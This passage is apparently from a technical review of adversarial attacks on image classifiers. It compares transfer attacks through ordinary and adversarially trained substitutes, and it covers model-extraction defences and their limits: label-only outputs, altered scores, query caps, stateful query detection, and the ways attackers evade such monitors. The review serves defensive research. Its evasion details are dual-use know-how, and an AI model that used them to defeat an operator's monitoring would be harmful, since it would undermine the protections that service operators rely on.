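Djilani and colleagues repeated their attacks with an adversarially trained substitute. The table gives their results for the momentum method at 4/255, next to AutoAttack's direct success on the same targets:

| Target | Ordinary substitute | Robust substitute | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 15.96% | – |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 0.98% | 12.44% | 50.53% |
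| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 0.60% | 9.67% | 25.95% |
| Robust Swin-L | 0.51% | 8.94% | 25.98% |
| Mixture of a robust and an ordinary network | 2.00% | 7.59% | 25.48% |

Against the four defended targets, attacks through the robust substitute succeed between a quarter and somewhat more than a third as often as the direct attack. Attacks through the ordinary substitute succeed about 2% as often as the direct attack, or 8% against the mixture, which contains an ordinary network. Djilani and colleagues conclude that attackers do best when the substitute's robustness matches the target's.

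LGV's extra training, at a high learning rate, removed all of the robust substitute's robustness to AutoAttack. The substitute then behaved like an ordinary one, fooling the ordinary target 81.34% of the time and the robust Swin-L 1.57% of the time. This suggests that the substitute's current robustness matters, not its architecture or its earlier adversarial training.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, from November 2025, appears to disagree. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten as substitutes against the other defended models. For each of nine attacks, the correlation between the substitute's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. The paper concludes that the substitute's robustness isn't a significant factor.

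The two designs answer different questions:

| | Djilani and colleagues | *On the Trade-Off*, ranking test |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and limit | ImageNet, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
| Substitutes | one ordinary, one robust, for most attacks | ten robust ones, from weakest to strongest |
| Targets | one ordinary and four defended, reported separately | all the other defended models, averaged |

Djilani and colleagues compare robust substitutes with ordinary ones, while the ranking test compares more robust substitutes with less robust ones. The papers agree where they overlap. In the November 2025 paper's main CIFAR-10 experiment, attacks from ordinary substitutes lowered defended targets' accuracy by an average of 2.54 points. Attacks from the weakest defended substitute lowered it by 7.15 points, from the median one by 9.00 and from the strongest by 8.27. Using any defended substitute accounts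 for most of the increase. On ImageNet, the corresponding drops are 1.70, 3.41, 4.22 and 4.38 points.

The ranking test is also weaker evidence than it may seem from the figure of 68 models, because it has only ten substitutes. With that few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be unlikely by chance, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. It also averages over all the targets, so it can't show whether a weakly robust substitute works best on weakly robust targets. Neither paper tests that kind of matching.

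The July 2026 paper reports results for each pair of four robust classifiers separately, and the success rate seems to depend more on the target than on the substitute. At 4/255, PGD examples made on the other three classifiers fooled the robust ViT-B 7.4% to 13.6% of the time and the robust ConvNeXt-B 1.4% to 2.2% of the time. Direct PGD attacks also fooled the ViT-B more often, at 42.0% compared with 14.2% for the ConvNeXt-B. Transferred attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time on average across all pairs, so the paper's claim that breaching one defence exposes the whole family is much better supported for purifiers than for adversarially trained classifiers.

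An attacker who expects a robust target should use a robust substitute, and probably doesn't need to find one of exactly the right strength. For ordinary targets, the better substitute depends on the size of the perturbation. In *Defense That Attacks*, at 16/255, robust substitutes reduced ordinary targets to 26.58% accuracy on average, while ordinary substitutes reduced them to 32.88%. At 4/255, in the table above, ordinary substitutes were more effective. Robust networks tend to respond to visible features such as an animal's outline, which a change of 16 brightness levels can disturb for any classifier but a change of 4 often can't. The papers also used different attacks and networks, so perturbation size may not fully explain the reversal.

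*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* describes a trade-off between a substitute's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the target's. It finds that these two factors together explain nearly as much of the variation in transfer as all four factors it measured. A little adversarial training, which makes a substitute mildly robust, can also make it smoother without moving its gradients far from an ordinary target's. Since an attacker can get smoothness without querying the target, queries are mainly useful for improving gradient similarity.

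### Where queries add something

Distilling a copy of the target gains an attacker little if public models are already similar enough to it. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) attacked undefended classifiers from 24 public models with 11 attack methods. The best combination of model and method reduced accuracy to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, which distillation can't improve on. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which of the 264 combinations was best, but trying a few of them takes far fewer queries than training a copy.

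The case for querying the target is stronger when no public model resembles it, but even then queries may not help. Distilled substitutes did no better than substitutes trained on the original labels against the eight-classifier version of Buffer Zones, and did worse against Defense-GAN.

PubDef may be the most interesting target for a distilled substitute, because it was designed to defend against attacks from public models. It trains a classifier on adversarial examples crafted on three or four public models, one for each style of training (ordinary, adversarial and so on). The models are chosen by training style because it affected the defence more than any other factor examined, which fits the finding that the main difference is between robust and ordinary substitutes. Under the most effective attack among the 264 combinations, the CIFAR-10 version kept 88.6% accuracy, compared with 68.8%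 for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture. It also classified 96.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 96.3% for the undefended network.

These figures are for an attacker who can't train a network or make many queries. Public models presumably don't share PubDef's remaining weaknesses, so the obvious way to find them is to query PubDef itself. But a substitute trained on PubDef's labels for clean images would probably be another ordinary network of the kind PubDef was trained to resist. The queries would have to include perturbed images on which PubDef and the public models give different answers.

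## What an operator can do against copying: limited outputs and query monitoring

The operator of a pipeline can make distillation harder by limiting what each answer contains and which accounts may keep submitting images. Most studies of these measures focus on preventing theft, so they report the copy's accuracy, and few measure transfer. An operator worried about adversarial examples needs to know whether a measure lowers the substitute's fidelity or its transfer success rate, or only makes the same substitute harder to build.

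### Returning less

The simplest measure is to return only a label, which considerably lowered the transfer success rate in experiments by Shi and colleagues. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) also found in *PRADA* that probabilities help adversarial examples transfer, although labels are enough to train an accurate substitute.

A copier may lose very little accuracy when the classifier returns only labels instead of probabilities. In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) trained copies on 50,000 answers from a CIFAR-10 classifier and reached 81.4% accuracy with probabilities and 81.6% with labels. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 60.5% with either output on CIFAR-100. Ullah and Khojasteh attribute their result to the classifier's overconfidence. On the median image, it gave its chosen class a probability above 0.99999, so the probabilities added almost no information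 to the label.

For such a classifier, rounding the probabilities is often the same as returning only a label, because at two decimals 0.99999 becomes 1.00 and every other class gets 0.00. Rounding does more against attacks that need precise logits, such as the one Jagielski and colleagues used to recover a small network's weights. Returning only labels still doesn't rule out an exact copy in principle. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes an attack that recovers small networks from labels alone, but it works only on networks with a single output and takes too much computation for networks with many neurons.

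Honest users lose something too. Anyone who ranks images by score, or sends uncertain cases to a person, can't do so with labels.

### Altering the scores

An operator can also keep returning probabilities but make them bad training material. ADS-C does this with a small network of the operator's own, which stands in for the attacker's substitute. For each image x and class k, it estimates how much worse that network would become if it learned to give class k slightly more probability. With Δₖ(x) for this estimate and qₖ(x) for the true probability, the system returns

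softmax(log qₖ(x) + λ(x) · Δₖ(x)).

The method raises the probability of the classes that would most mislead a substitute. It limits the strength of this change, λ(x), separately for each image so that the top class stays on top. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 4 in log-probability, no other class is close, and each unit of λ closes the gap by 10. The limit is then (4 − 0.05)/10 = 0.395, where 0.05 is the minimum lead the method preserves. Without such a limit, one setting lowered the CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy by 12.2 points and the copy's by only 5.9.

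With the limit, the classifier loses no accuracy. The copies' accuracy depends on what they learn from:

| Copy trained on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered probabilities | 81.4% | 47.3% |
| Altered probabilities | 51.8% | 30.0% |
| Labels only | 81.6% | 47.0% |

Altering the probabilities also reduces fidelity, from 83% to 52% on CIFAR-10. But an attacker who knows about the defence can ignore the probabilities and train on the labels, so the defence protects no better than returning only labels. *FlowGuard* (2026) makes the same objection to score-altering defences in general. Honest users who rely on the scores get misleading ones, and might be better off with none.

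Caliber instead adds Gaussian noise to the logits, and only for accounts that the operator already suspects. It measures the usual gap between the top two logits and scales the noise to that gap, so the operator can choose how accurate the answers to a suspected account are. On CIFAR-100, noise that lowered the classifier's accuracy from 64.0% to 47.2% lowered the copies' accuracy from about 60% to about 50%. The copies were more accurate than the noisy answers they learned from because training averages out some of the noise.

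Repeating queries removes more of the noise, as it does with random transformations. With 16 queries per image, or 400,000 in total for the attacker's 25,000 images, the copy's accuracy returned to 60.4%. When the noise depended only on the image, so that a repeated query got the same answer, 16 queries per image gave an accuracy of 50.3%. Unlike ADS-C, Caliber also works on a system that returns only labels, but it then has to make some of them wrong. In that setting, a copy made with one query per image had 44.9% accuracy. Voting over as many as 64 queries per image raised this to 56.0%, still below the 60.5% reached without a defence.

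Wang and colleagues describe Caliber as a way to make copying harder, not to prevent it. At this setting, an honest user under suspicion loses about a quarter of the classifier's accuracy, which is a milder penalty than losing the account.

Neither study crafted adversarial examples on its copies. Adversarial examples made on less accurate substitutes sometimes transfer as well as those made on more accurate ones, so a ten-point loss in a copy's accuracy doesn't show how much protection the operator gets against them.

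### Caps and charges

A cap on queries hurts attackers who rely entirely on the target. Shi and colleagues tested attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries and a target that returned probabilities. Five older methods that generate their own images reached only 10.7% to 13.4% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Shi and colleagues' own substitute reached 88.8%, but most of that accuracy came from the diffusion model. Zhao and colleagues conclude from such efficient attacks that rate limits may become increasingly ineffective.

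That is true for theft, but a query cap may still be useful to the operator of a defended pipeline, since a diffusion model gives the substitute no information about a private purifier. Mahmood and colleagues' attack was much weaker with few queries than with many, but the attacker with few queries also had far fewer original images. A cap alone would therefore probably weaken the attack less.

Query caps also make noise more effective, because repeating queries to average out the noise uses up the limit. In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, the attacker has 102,400 queries, enough for only 20,480 images if each is queried five times.

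Charging ordinary prices for queries does little to prevent copying. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the price that Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) use in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, 400,000 labels cost $600, and the 9,600 behind the best-known early result cost about $14. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) instead proposes making users solve a computational puzzle before they can read an answer. The puzzles get harder as the estimated amount of information that an account has extracted grows. The answers stay accurate, so an attacker who solves the puzzles can still train an equally good substitute.

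### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Stateful detection looks for suspicious patterns in a record of past queries, whereas a detector inside the pipeline judges each image alone. Attacks that query the target directly submit many slightly different versions of one image, and Chen and colleagues built stateful detection to catch them. A network turns each image into 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar numbers. The system then computes the average distance from a new query to its 50 nearest neighbours among the same user's earlier queries. If the average is below a threshold, the system raises an alarm, clears the history and cancels the account.

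The Boundary Attack, a hard-label method, needed an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms for each adversarial example on CIFAR-10. That is one alarm per 51 queries, which is about the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries to raise an alarm. An attacker would need hundreds of accounts to make one adversarial example.

Chen and colleagues also tested a small substitute attack, in which they trained a local network on 8,192 noisy copies of a single image, labelled by the target, and used that network to craft an adversarial example. The attack succeeded for 14% of images and set off 82 alarms, although they gave the attacker information about the detector that an outsider wouldn't have. Such a detector would probably also have flagged Hashemi and colleagues' largest sets of noisy copies, and the many versions of each image that they submitted while crafting adversarial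 examples. It is harder to judge whether it would flag a training set with only a few copies of each image.

The detector in *PRADA* is designed to detect copying itself. It measures the distances between a user's queries, which roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary images but not for most synthetic ones. Juuti and colleagues report that it caught every earlier copying attack without a false alarm, including the 2016 loop. The loop is fairly easy to detect because six rounds produce 64 closely related images from each starting image.

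A detector that looks for similar queries won't catch an attacker who sends distinct natural images, but those images may still be unusual for the service. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, trained a classifier to separate the kind of images the target classifies from other photographs, and it recognised up to 99% of the attacker's queries. They assumed that honest users submit only images of the target's kind. They say that no existing detector, including their own, applies if the attacker has such images too.

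The table combines these results with some inference:

| Attacker's training images | Similar to one another | Unlike ordinary traffic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of noisy copies of one image | yes | probably | tested |
| Synthetic images from the 2016 loop | yes | yes | tested |
| Public photographs of unrelated things | no | yes | tested |
| Diffusion-model images of the target's classes | mostly no | unclear | inference |
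| Natural images of the target's kind | no | no | partly tested |

The last row matters most here because Mahmood and colleagues' attacker starts with such images. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *MISLEADER* that most defences against copying assume the attacker will send unusual queries, so they protect much less in realistic use. They propose replacing the target with an ensemble of distilled models trained to be hard to copy while staying accurate for ordinary users.

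Detection can make a copy worse as well as more expensive, if the operator stops answering queries in time. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) reports results for Fashion-MNIST. With its detector, the score of a copy trained on random photographs from another domain fell from 78.7 to 56.7, but the score of a copy trained on one kind of perturbed image fell only from 65.7 to 64.9.

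False alarms limit how strict an operator can be. Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if a user submitted them all. That is 50 alarms for 50,000 harmless images, and the user would lose the account at the first one. Chen and colleagues concede that a real service may need a lower false-alarm rate. An attacker who submitted the same images to label a training set would set off the same alarms, so the operator couldn't tell the attacker from a harmless user.

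Later work has found further weaknesses. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), comparing a query with one earlier query at a time produces false alarms and is less robust against adaptive attackers. *Blacklight* (2020) criticises Chen and colleagues' detector for clearing its history after each alarm, which leaves it catching only a small share of an attack's queries. Blacklight compares compact fingerprints of images. It reduced some attacks' success to 0%, but researchers have since evaded it too. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) therefore also tracks how the answers to a sequence of queries change over time.

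Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts, so researchers have pooled queries from all users. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), which studies language models, warns that pooling may leak information between users and that its monitor flags legitimate evaluation as readily as copying. It recommends human review before any penalty. Such monitoring would affect researchers who test a pipeline from outside, since their queries look like an attacker's.

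### When refused queries cost more

Most papers measure an attack's cost by its total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for systems that filter forbidden content. An accepted image costs the attacker almost nothing, but a refused one may lead to a suspension. They propose

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_refused · c_refused,

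where Q_total counts all queries, Q_refused counts those that the filter refuses, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_refused is the much larger extra cost of a refusal.

By this measure, existing direct attacks perform poorly. The researchers ran six on ImageNet, treating the correct class as forbidden, and at least half of each attack's queries returned that class. RayS needed only 328 queries per image, but 244 of them would have been refused.

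They then redesigned several attacks to get fewer refusals, which required more accepted queries. In a test on a content filter, the original RayS made 225 queries per image, of which 172 were refused. The redesigned version made 311, or 38% more, but only 79 were refused. If an operator suspended accounts after seven refusals, the original would use up 25 accounts per image and the redesigned version 12.

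Two later papers dispute how much the redesigned attacks help. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that some of them make millions of accepted queries for every hundred refused ones. If one refused query counts as much as 1,000 accepted ones, a million accepted queries count as much as 1,000 refusals. Debenedetti and colleagues call their attacks under an l2 limit probably impractical for this reason. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred refusals are enough to alert a defender.

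Once a substitute is ready, the attacker needs to submit each image only once. But training the substitute also causes refusals, because the attacker needs examples of forbidden images as well as permitted ones. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't measure how many. If an attacker used the filter to label 10,000 images and it refused half of them, training would cause 5,000 refusals. The redesigned RayS needed 103 to 181 refusals per image at a limit of 8/255, so the substitute would reduce the total number of refusals only after 28 to 49 adversarial images.

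An ordinary classifier of animals and vehicles has no forbidden class, so it would refuse images only if it had a detector. The operator could then penalize accounts for refusals only if honest users rarely got them. The eight-classifier version of Buffer Zones appears to refuse so many unmodified images that suspending accounts after seven refusals would soon remove nearly all users.

### Attacks that need no queries

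All these measures act on queries, and an attacker with a good public substitute sends none before submitting the finished examples. A query cap, a puzzle or altered scores would not have affected the experiment that used a public purifier to attack private purifiers. A stateful detector would have received one adversarial version of each image and no similar queries to compare it with. Watermarks, which let an owner recognise a stolen model later, don't help if the attacker never publishes the substitute.

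Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest combining their detector with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of FGSM examples made with an ordinary substitute from 73.8% to 14.4%. The hardened classifier also got 14.6% of unmodified images wrong, up from 7.8%, so it misclassified the transferred examples no more often than ordinary images. But Chen and colleagues didn't test a robust substitute, which would probably have done better against a hardened target.

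Query limits are therefore most useful for a pipeline that already resists attacks transferred from public models, as PubDef does. An attacker would need to submit perturbed images to such a pipeline, and these are also the images that monitoring is most likely to detect.
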